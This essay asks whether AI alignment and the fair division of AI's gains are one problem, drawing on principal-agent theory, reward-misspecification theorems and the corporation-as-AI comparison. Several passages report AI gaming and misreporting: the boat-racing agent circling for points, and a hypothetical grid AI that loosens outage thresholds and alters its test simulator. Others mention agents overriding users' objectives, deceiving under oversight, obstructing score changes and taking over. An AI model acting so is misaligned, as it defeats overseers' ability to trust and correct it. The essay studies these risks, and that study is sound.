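# AI alignment and the fair distribution of AI's gains: one problem or two?

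## What the two problems are, and what "the same" could mean

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. The distribution problem is the question of who should receive the income, ownership and power that AI creates, and how to achieve that division. Computer scientists have done most of the work on alignment, and economists, political philosophers and governments have done most of the work on distribution.

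Some writers think this separation is a mistake. A company that harms its neighbours in pursuit of quarterly profit looks much like an AI system that pursues a badly chosen score. If the two are alike in the ways that matter, one theory, or even one set of reforms, might work for both. Others think the likeness is superficial, because a perfectly obedient AI could still make ten people rich and everyone else poor. How much the two camps disagree depends on what each means by "alignment", a word people use in several ways.

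### From one operator to everyone affected

The researcher Paul Christiano gives a narrow and much-cited definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or buy apples because they believe their employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant still counts as aligned, because the definition concerns motive, not knowledge or ability. Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to a machine, and finds "what H wants" harder still. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he called the property "intent alignment".

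He deliberately left out the question of which goals are right. He thought a broader definition would include many subproblems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. Fair division looks like one of those subproblems, so anyone who adopts the narrow definition has already, perhaps without noticing, taken a view on whether the two problems belong together.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, complain that many definitions of alignment leave open whose goals count. They say an AI system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else, and *social alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. They classify Christiano's definition as direct alignment, since an operator may well want something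 that hurts other people.

In their first example, Ted builds a tool to screen job applications and removes race from the training data to keep it free of racial bias. Its recommendations are still biased, because it picks up the bias through names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the tool doesn't do what Ted wanted. In their second example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It also makes users much more politically polarised, and Mark keeps it running after he finds out. The system achieved the goal he gave it, so this is a failure of social alignment.

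Korinek and Balwit then retell Mark's story, but this time the polarisation dismays him. This version is a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. The software and its effects on users are the same in both versions, so an engineer could not tell which failure had occurred without knowing what Mark wanted.

Ted's tool is hard to classify under Christiano's definition, which doesn't count an honest mistake as misalignment. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that some definitions cover only what a system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. Direct alignment is therefore somewhat broader than intent alignment, though both consider only whether a system is aligned with its operator.

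### How wages come into it

The difference between direct and social alignment is due to externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. A surveillance system imposes an externality on the people it watches. Externalities can also be good, as when a research tool yields discoveries worth far more to the public than to the firm that built the tool.

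Korinek and Balwit count job losses here too. If AI systems displace workers without creating enough new jobs, demand for labour falls across the economy, wages fall with it, and inequality rises. Economists call an effect that works through prices a *pecuniary externality*. So if alignment means social alignment, it includes a large part of the distribution problem.

Unlike pollution, which destroys something, a fall in wages in a textbook competitive market is mostly a transfer, with employers gaining roughly what workers lose. An economist who cares only about total output can ignore the transfer. It becomes a failure of social alignment only if society also cares who holds the money. Korinek and Balwit say that if society's goals include an equitable distribution of income, a tax on excessive automation could pay the workers who lose their jobs. They would not ban automation. Social alignment,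 as they define it, requires only that harms and benefits are balanced as society would choose, not that externalities fall to zero. For example, most societies allow a company's AI to take customers from a rival, even though this seriously harms the rival.

Because people disagree, Korinek and Balwit call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against a ranking of outcomes that society generally agrees on. People agree on little about how income should be divided, but Korinek and Balwit suggest that nearly everyone may agree that nobody should build a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without making sure that people have enough to live on. As long as people have that minimum, a system could be socially aligned in their sense under a wide range of divisions, some of them very unequal.

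### What there is to divide

Suppose an accounting firm spends $10 million a year on staff, and an AI system can do the same work for $2 million. If rival firms have the same software, competition may push fees down and pass the $8 million saving to clients. If the firm has few rivals, it keeps the saving as profit and its share price rises. The remaining accountants may win some of it in higher wages, and the government may tax some. Part of the saving is the pay of accountants who have left, so how much society gains depends on what they do next. The software behaves identically in all these cases, and who gets the saving depends on competition, bargaining, ownership and tax law.

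Political power also belongs on the list, though it is harder to quantify. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) counts political influence, information, education and healthcare among the things a society must distribute, alongside income and goods. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) points out that AI is arriving amid extreme inequality of wealth and political power, and he expects this inequality to magnify the damage. Wealth and power are hard to separate because people with a large share of the money can spend some of it to influence the rules for dividing the rest.

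As for what would make a division fair, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes broad agreement that fairness matters and no universally accepted axiom of what it is. Three common standards are equal shares, priority for the worst-off, and a guaranteed minimum. They can come apart. Take three people who each have an income of 10, and three ways in which AI might change that:

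- 15, 15 and 15
- 18, 40 and 90
- 11, 60 and 150

"Solving the distribution problem" has no fixed meaning until somebody names the standard. Someone who wants equal shares among three people picks the split of 15, 15 and 15. Someone who puts the worst-off first picks 18, 40 and 90, because the poorest person gets more there than under any other split. Someone who asks only that nobody fall below 10 accepts any of them. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who applies egalitarian norms of justice to AI, asks for particular attention to the worst-off.

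Cullen O'Keefe (2020), in *AI Benefits Post 2*, made an early distinction between alignment and this whole area, which he called AI benefits. He used Gabriel's list of six things an AI might be aligned with. Five of them concern a particular person: their instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have with full information, and their objective interests. An AI could match any of these without being beneficial, because the person may want something harmful, or because what is good for one person may do nothing for others. The sixth is what the AI morally ought to do, and O'Keefe argues that only alignment with this is beneficial by definition. He adds that AI need not be well aligned to be beneficial, though alignment might help.

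"Beneficial" and "fairly shared" mean somewhat different things. O'Keefe puts wellbeing first and treats equality as a secondary goal, alongside autonomy, democratic decision-making and modesty in prediction. But he thinks anyone trying to raise total wellbeing has to consider distribution too, because an extra dollar probably helps a poor person more than a rich one.

### Four claims in one sentence

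"Alignment and distribution are the same problem" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

"The same" can mean that the two problems have the same structure. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a class of problems that can arise whenever people delegate tasks to an AI whose objectives are wrong or whose behaviour they cannot properly observe. This approach draws on principal-agent theory, which economists apply to shareholders and managers, or voters and politicians. If companies and states have a similar relationship to the public, then unfair distribution may have the same structure as misaligned AI. Even then, solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other.

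A stronger claim is that the two problems share a cause. Peter Eckersley, the late founder of the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, worried that market forces favour powerful profit-maximising AI systems that harm the public good. His former colleague Peli Grietzer says Eckersley saw the risks from advanced AI as a radical extension of those already posed by market failures and misaligned corporations. On this view, pressure for profit would cause both the dangerous systems and the unequal gains, and reducing it would help with both. But that pressure cannot be the only cause of misalignment. Ted did not know how to get what he wanted from the machine, and a charity or a public laboratory with no profit motive could make the same mistake.

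Another claim is that one problem contains the other. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that because people disagree about values, somebody must decide whose values govern, which makes alignment "inseparable from justice". In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk at Oxford, Gabriel (2025) similarly argued that "helpful, honest and harmless" is an incomplete target for AI, and that the right target is a set of principles produced by fair processes. This makes fairness part of alignment, but an AI system can treat people's claims fairly even if the money it earns is divided unfairly. A chatbot could be fair to every user while all its subscription revenue went to a handful of shareholders. Alignment would contain the distribution problem only if it also covered how that revenue is divided.

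The claim that the two problems have the same remedy matters most in practice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, because an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation operating it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) instead recommends separating the social side of AI from the technological side. It also recommends taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law and widening the duties of corporations. These measures address problems of capitalism that AI worsens but did not create. Korinek and Balwit also see different remedies, with more robust implementation for direct alignment and governance for social alignment. People who favour separation would accept the premise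 of *Full-Stack Alignment* that obedient AI can still do harm, but they disagree that the two jobs should be done together.

### Can either be solved alone?

A simple test of whether the two problems are distinct is whether each could be solved while the other remained unsolved. If we use "aligned" in the direct sense, there are four combinations of solved and unsolved.

| | Fair division of the gains | Unfair division of the gains |
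|---|---|---|
| **AI does what its operators want** | Systems work as intended; wide ownership, taxes or competition spread the proceeds | Systems work as intended for a few owners; others lose wages and influence |
| **AI does not do what its operators want** | Ownership is wide and taxes are generous, but systems misfire, and there is less to share or nothing | Systems misfire, and a few owners keep whatever gains there are |

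It is easy to imagine obedient AI whose gains are divided unfairly. Ajeya Cotra's *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* uses perfect alignment to mean only that AI systems will not want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent. *alignment is not all you need* also supposes that whoever develops the AI chooses not to dominate anybody. Even then, it is unclear how people would keep any economic power once AI had automated all the jobs.

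Whether fair division is possible without alignment depends on how alignment fails. If the failures are of Ted's kind, a society can have flawed tools and still share out what they produce. If an AI takes control from humans altogether, there may be nothing left to share, which would make fair division impossible in practice.

Replacing direct alignment with social alignment can empty the table's top right cell. If society has agreed on a standard of fair shares and counts wage losses among the harms, AI that leaves the gains unfairly divided is not socially aligned, so the cell is empty by definition. If society's standard is total consumption, or if it has not agreed on one, cases can still fall in that cell.

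The test has limits, too. One convincing case of aligned AI with unfair shares is enough to refute the claim that solving alignment, in that sense, would also solve distribution, but not the claim that the two problems have a common cause. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and many smokers get only one of them. Similarly, LaCroix writes that the three dimensions along which he thinks alignment can fail (objectives, information and whose interests count) are separable in analysis but not independent in fact. In predictive policing, for instance, software trained on past arrests sends officers back to neighbourhoods that the police already patrolled heavily, and the new arrests then seem to confirm the prediction. The measure is faulty because arrests track police activity better than they track crime, and the communities harmed are those least able to get it corrected. Whether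 one problem can exist without the other is therefore a separate question from how often it does.

### Six problems with one name

Some of the quarrel is about vocabulary. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that writers on alignment often leave even "values" undefined. The word "alignment" itself has spread into economics, where O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) gave a paper the title *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. In an essay of February 2024 for the AI Objectives Institute, drawing on internal writing by TJ (tushita jha), Grietzer listed six problems, each of which somebody in the field calls "the Alignment Problem":

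- preventing AI agents from developing goals of their own and taking over
- making AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at solving problems as the user or designer specified them
- making sure AI enhances human agency and does not erode it
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function, meaning a full ranking of what people want
- making sure AI leads to desirable outcomes for society in the long run

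The distribution of wealth and power falls under desirable long-run outcomes, and partly under human agency, since people without income or influence have fewer choices. It does not fall under intelligibility or reliable problem-solving. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether distribution is "part of alignment". Joe Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is between these uses. It has two goals, avoiding a loss of control and getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. The second goal goes beyond obedience but does not specify how the benefits should be divided.

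Agreeing on a vocabulary would not end the argument, however. Grietzer complains that talk of a single Alignment Problem hides theories about how the six relate. One such theory, which he calls the Berkeley Model after a research group at the University of California, reduces all six to learning a human utility function. On that model, an AI that has learned what humans want is effectively enough to secure a good future, which would presumably include a tolerable division of wealth. This claim about the world may be false. Grietzer doubts it, partly because an AI can understand what people value without caring about it, and partly because he expects powerful systems to be composites of many parts, shaped by the firms and markets that deploy them.

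He is just as wary of the obvious fix, adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one. He thinks the phrase wrongly implies that designing good institutions means getting people to carry out a utility function fixed in advance. He prefers to speak of two complementary efforts, safety engineering and the reform of the institutions that build and govern AI. He also concedes that the two are linked, because an AI system must be at least minimally controllable before it can serve a corporation's profit motive. The common fear that owners will use AI to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense therefore assumes some success with direct alignment.

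## How delegation goes wrong: imperfect measures and conflicting interests

The idea that misaligned AI and unfair distribution share a structure comes mostly from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that deals with people who act on behalf of others. A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, as when someone with a broken car hires a mechanic. If an AI system is also an agent in this sense, then economists have spent half a century on something close to the alignment problem, and the tools they use to deal with managers who misbehave might also work on AI.

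### What disloyalty costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), one of the founding papers on delegation, defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The paper opens with Adam Smith's remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, cannot be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

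Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of this problem into three parts. Suppose that in one year a shop owner spends $5,000 on auditing his manager, which is a monitoring cost. The manager spends $2,000 on an insurance policy that repays the owner if the manager steals, which is a bonding cost. Her decisions still earn the owner $8,000 less than a perfectly loyal manager's would, which is the residual loss. The total agency cost is $15,000. Owners generally can't reduce this cost to zero, and trying is often foolish, since this owner would lose money by spending another $10,000 on audits to recover the last $8,000.

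They thought the problem was very general, and found it in universities, unions, cooperatives, government departments and even the co-authoring of their own paper. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) goes further and treats the value alignment problem and the principal-agent problem as one problem. In its account, the problem arises mainly from differing objectives and unequal information. For example, a mechanic would like to sell a repair, and the customer can't tell whether the car needs it. If the customer knew as much as the mechanic, the mechanic's different objective would do much less harm.

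Imperfect measures and conflicting interests are both easy to find in AI, but it is less clear that both are present when the gains from AI go to a few people. Someone who loses a job to software may know exactly what happened and why, but lack the power to change it. They also never delegated anything to the company that bought the software.

### Three steps at which delegation fails

Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into the right actions. Mark failed at the first step because his goal was too narrow, and the bias in Ted's screening tool was a failure at the third. To illustrate a failure at the second, they imagine Tim, who tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. He means his brother Jonathan, but the call wakes his boss.

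They also describe a tension in all three steps. An agent needs some discretion for the principal to benefit from its better knowledge or spare time, but that discretion also lets a misaligned agent do damage. If Tim's phone asked him to confirm every digit, it would never wake his boss, but it would save him no effort over dialing the number himself.

These steps concern only what the principal wants. To extend them to everyone, Korinek and Balwit make two assumptions: society has a complete ranking of the outcomes an AI system could bring about, and society builds and controls the system. Social alignment then becomes direct alignment with society as the operator, and the two problems have the same structure. Korinek and Balwit treat this as an idealised benchmark. In practice, people disagree about many outcomes, and private companies run most of the systems.

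### Paying for what can be counted

A principal who cannot observe everything usually rewards what she can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this can backfire. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the state test to improve her own rating.

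In their model, an agent divides her effort among several tasks and receives pay of αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed amount. Suppose a teacher finds an hour spent on creative thinking exactly as tiring as an hour of test preparation. With any positive bonus for test scores, she earns more by spending every hour on test preparation, so she spends none on creative thinking. A school that wants both therefore does best to pay no bonus for test scores.

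They prove a similar result for a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If neglecting these makes the job worthless, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, up to a limit, as salaried teachers do. An AI system that learns entirely from rewards has no such willingness to work without them, so removing a bad reward does not by itself produce good behaviour.

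Besides changing the pay, an employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to a second worker, so that a bonus for the first doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. Or the worker can own the asset they work with. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus. The franchisee can safely have strong sales incentives because she also loses money if the restaurant's long-term value falls.

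The fixed payment β affects how the principal and agent divide their combined surplus, but not the size of that surplus. If a school raises a teacher's salary by $5,000 and leaves her bonus unchanged, she is richer and the school is poorer, but in this model she teaches exactly as before. So the theory that is supposed to unite alignment and distribution, in this simple form, uses separate parameters for good behaviour and fair shares.

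The two settings are not always independent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes how selling the project to the agent can solve some agency problems. She pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns, so she has every reason to make good decisions. This works if she doesn't mind risk and can afford the lump sum. If she can't afford it, the principal generally has to choose between a larger total return and a larger share of it for himself. The existing distribution of wealth therefore limits which incentive problems people can solve.

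### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus on the reward function, the rule that scores how good each of an AI system's actions or outcomes is. They compare it with a contract. An ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and would align her perfectly. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a simple contract like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

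Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to the rewards used to train AI. Designers overlook side effects, save on engineering, and leave out goals that they don't know how to turn into a reward. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them as good contract lawyers plan for gaps.

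Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker to show how people cope with incomplete contracts. A robot that earns a reward only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply what her contract leaves out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need some equivalent. That equivalent would have to respond to circumstances rather than apply a fixed list of values. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, for example, breaking the vase may be the right thing to do.

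This brings alignment closer to questions about institutions, since the rules that fill the gap also determine who pays for the vase. But a worker can perfectly follow a clear rule that makes the wrong person pay.

### What happens to whatever the score omits

Suppose a factory has ten units of effort to divide between output, x, and safety, y. Welfare is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The best split is five and five, which gives welfare of 4.47. If the owner cares about both but tells the AI that runs the factory to maximise output, the AI puts all ten units into output and welfare falls to 3.16.

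In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot can change the features, but resources are limited, so eventually it can raise one only by lowering another. The person gives the robot a score that covers only J of the features (J < L), and the robot maximizes that score.

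Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the robot's score ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, even a robot with no hostility would lower it, because it could use the freed resources on a feature in the score to do better.

The lowest value may be tolerable, though. A factory that began with only one unit of output and one of safety, and so a welfare of 2, would still gain by moving to ten and zero. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, however low. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or very bad. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of a feature adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires (with some technical conditions). Second,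 at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the factory, replacing the square roots with logarithms has this effect, because welfare then falls without limit as safety approaches zero. The danger of an incomplete score therefore depends partly on how bad things can get in the areas it omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The designers score only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens when they score any other pair. Early results can therefore be a poor guide to whether a score is safe.

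The first of the two proposed repairs is for the robot to leave the omitted features unchanged. If the factory starts with four units of output, four of safety and two idle, the robot can use the idle units to raise output to six, and welfare rises from 4.00 to 4.45. However, it is difficult to get a robot to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The second repair is for the person to keep changing the score. Suppose the factory starts with eight units of output and two of safety, which gives a welfare of 4.24. Safety is scarcer, so an extra unit of it is worth more, and the owner tells the robot to raise safety. As the robot trades output for safety one unit at a time, welfare rises to 4.38, then 4.45, then 4.47, when there are five units of each. If the owner doesn't intervene at that point, the robot continues until there is no output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell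 prove that this method improves welfare if the robot works slowly enough for the person to react, wastes no resources and doesn't obstruct changes to its score. If the robot might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two repairs leads to the best possible state.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies very capable systems that a designer rewards purely for outcomes. They imagine an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are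 too many others to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a safe score would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. Describing one acceptable outcome for the grid might take terabytes, and the AI would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was unattainable. The proof assumes that knowing how much the designer values one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or only about others in the same cluster. Real preferences are more regular. Marklund and colleagues argue that this regularity is unlikely to help enough, but they have worked out its effect only for an extreme special case, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

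They propose limiting how hard the system optimises. They show that a suitably limited system can do better than one that acts at random, even when the score is too crude for a very capable system to use safely. This is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken a bonus that rewards only part of the job.

### One factory with two different owners

The ten-unit factory can also end up with ten units for output and zero for safety without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the owner lives far away and safety protects only the neighbours. The owner knows they will be harmed but still tells the AI to maximise output. The machines do what they did before, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies equally to both cases because it depends only on what the score includes. This is the best argument that alignment and fair distribution share a structure, and I think it succeeds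 as a description of how the harm comes about.

The two cases need different remedies. An owner who cares about safety but forgot to include it in the score will gladly correct the mistake, because doing so raises her own welfare from 3.16 to 4.47. The distant owner has no reason to change the score, because moving to five and five would raise the neighbours' welfare from zero to 2.24 but reduce the owner's from 3.16 to 2.24. Better methods for specifying goals would only help this owner get ten and zero more reliably. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second repair also fails here, because it relies on a person who notices the loss and wants to reverse it.

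Something has to change the owner's incentives or the neighbours' rights. Suppose the law makes the owner compensate the neighbours in full whenever safety falls below five units. The owner then does best by choosing five and five, which gives each side 2.24. Suppose instead that the neighbours have no such right but can bargain freely, with payments in the same units as welfare. Moving to five and five gains them 2.24 and loses the owner 0.93, so both sides are better off if the neighbours pay the owner any amount between those two figures. The factory again operates at five and five, but the owner now has at least 3.16 and the neighbours have at most 1.31.

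Both arrangements remove the inefficiency and produce the same total, 4.47, but they divide it very differently. Fully correcting an externality can therefore leave the distribution problem unsolved.

How to divide a fixed total is another separate question. Suppose the factory is at five and five and brings in $100, which the owner and a worker must share. They could split it 90/10 or 50/50. Output, safety and the total are the same either way, so neither a better score for the AI nor a liability rule settles which split is right.

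Someone who thinks the two problems are one could reply that society should apply the square roots to people's incomes as well. The square roots add up to 12.65 for the 90/10 split and 14.14 for the 50/50 split, so the unequal split looks like another failure to maximise the right thing. But simply adding the incomes gives 100 for both splits, so choosing square roots instead is a judgement about how much equality matters.

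### Where the comparison strains

The most obvious difference between AI systems and human agents is where their goals come from. Economists usually take an agent's goals as given. A firm can't remove an employee's dislike of hard work, so it offers a bonus. AI developers, however, shape their systems' goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that this difference seems critical, because in principle a designer and an AI system share the same goal. But they argue that once training has begun, any gap between the stated reward and the designer's real aim creates a conflict of interest like the one between an employer and an employee.

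Korinek and Balwit think there is a "deeper equivalence" between the two situations. Programmers also have to work around systems they can't fully redesign, and parents, managers, military leaders and religions all try to change what people want. So the difference is one of degree, but it matters when choosing a remedy. A developer can retrain a model thousands of times before anyone uses it. Governments can't do that to a company's shareholders, so they have to rely on taxes, liability and ownership rules.

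People who use AI are often somewhere between the two. Most can't retrain the model they rely on, and Phelps and Ranson (2023), replying to a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, argue that this makes the economists' assumptions more realistic for pre-trained models. They tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode the user's objectives. The models are old and one shopping task is weak evidence, but most users still can't change a model's goals.

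Principal-agent theory's account of hidden information carries over better to AI agents. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) notes that language-model agents can hold information their principals can't see, partly because some of their reasoning depends on inaccessible parameters. It also notes recent evidence of deception under oversight. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for systems that make decisions people can't interpret and operate at superhuman speed and scale. The theory may therefore be more useful for explaining why AI agents cause trouble than for preventing it.

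### Hanson's challenge

The biggest dispute about applying this theory to AI began in 2019. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, while people gradually lose control. In a worse version, systems that seek influence eventually take over. Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing he knew of in the large literature on agency problems supported such an outcome.

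His argument depends on *agency rents*, the extra income that agents can earn because others can't see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in line with the work, so that if an agent does twice as much, the principal loses about twice as much to disloyalty but also gains about twice as much overall. Christiano's story seemed to require losses that grow much faster than gains. Yet economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent can be, and they typically find modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run the kingdom would be better off with stupider advisers.

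For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson reviewed the literature and consulted economists. When asked, Christiano told them that his scenario did not require enormous rents. In it, AI systems would earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and use it later. Agency theory covers how much an agent can extract from the job, but not what the agent does afterwards. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an employee uses her wages to buy a gun and shoots her employer, the employer's death is not an agency rent.

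They thought the theory was even less informative about accidents, in which an AI does something catastrophic that its designers never imagined. Almost all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out such accidents. Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. A small change in a model's assumptions can also reverse its conclusion, and most of the models assume that courts will enforce contracts.

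Stuart Armstrong had made the last point against Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so the reassuring results depend on institutions or rivals that can punish the agent. The child monarch's clever advisers are likewise safe only as long as somebody can stop them. Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security might be a closer comparison, since guards have sometimes killed the kings they protected.

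Hanson replied in the comments that they had misrepresented him. He had said only that anyone who thought AI was radically different bore the burden of argument, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He also thought their criticism would apply to any economic theory, since all theories make assumptions, and he pointed out that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. These are fair points about method. But the literature still lacks models of the case that worries people most, an agent that nobody can punish, and that gap is not evidence that such an agent would be safe.

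Both sides agree that rents matter, because they determine how rich AI systems themselves could become. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if tasks become more complex or harder to monitor, and to fall if AI systems compete with each other. That competition may be fierce because the systems are easy to copy. Hanson expects that most of the wealth AI generates could go to the owners of capital. On that view, better alignment reduces the share that AI systems keep and increases the share that goes to their owners.

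## Whether corporations are an example of misaligned AI

The factory owner in the last section was a person, but most large factories belong to companies, and some writers think that a company is itself a misaligned artificial intelligence. If they are right, people have lived with misaligned AI for centuries, and the unequal ownership of wealth may be one of its effects. Alignment and distribution would then be closer to a single problem than the theory of delegation alone suggests.

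### Agents made out of people

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation meets this definition. It also has goals, makes plans, and keeps its knowledge partly in databases and memos but mostly in the minds of its staff. Kuipers, a computer scientist, thinks a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. His example is Apple's firing of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent.

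Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, and that people had overlooked corporations, the artificial creatures they already lived with. Corporations have no natural lifespan, so they can earn compound interest for longer than any human. Those that fail to protect their wealth tend to disappear, and the survivors spend some of their wealth on influencing voters and laws. In the worst future he describes, corporations subjugate people rather than exterminate them, as people have subjugated chickens and dairy cows.

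His definition of "corporate entities" covers governments, unions, churches and charities as well as businesses, so anyone who uses the argument against capitalism has to explain why it doesn't count equally against the state.

Kuipers also denies that companies have to put profit first. American courts have sometimes come close to requiring it. In 1919 a Michigan court ruled that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and in 2010 a Delaware court found that the founders of Craigslist had wronged a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of its value. But courts generally presume that directors act in the company's interests, and directors may consider workers, customers or the environment if they can justify it as serving shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company that owns a lot of coastal property could justify spending on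 climate change. A corporation's goal is therefore looser than "maximise profit", and people can change it without abolishing corporations.

### Paperclips and revenue

The comparison reached a much larger audience in December 2017, when two science fiction writers each compared companies to an imagined AI that pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences. In one version of the thought experiment, the AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it eventually turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including things people need to survive.

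In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Companies have different official goals, such as making batteries on wheels (Tesla) or putting payloads into orbit (SpaceX), but they all pursue revenue because a company without it goes bust or gets bought. AI researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means. Stross adds that changing the rules is sometimes an easier way for companies to get revenue than selling a better product. He describes the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries as a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars.

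*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are capable of such reflection, which he calls insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. He suggests that technology billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that is how they run their own businesses. He wants companies to recognise that a larger market share doesn't justify ignoring everything else, though he doesn't want to abolish capitalism.

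Market share and revenue are proxies in the sense used in the previous section, and a company that pursues them too hard will sacrifice whatever they don't measure. Kuipers, Stross and Chiang all describe a real problem, but they disagree about what follows from it.

### What people conclude from the likeness

Some people conclude that corporations are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Others conclude that AI will be no worse than corporations, which have done a lot of good and haven't destroyed the world. Still others think the history of corporations can teach us how to handle AI. These conclusions need different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

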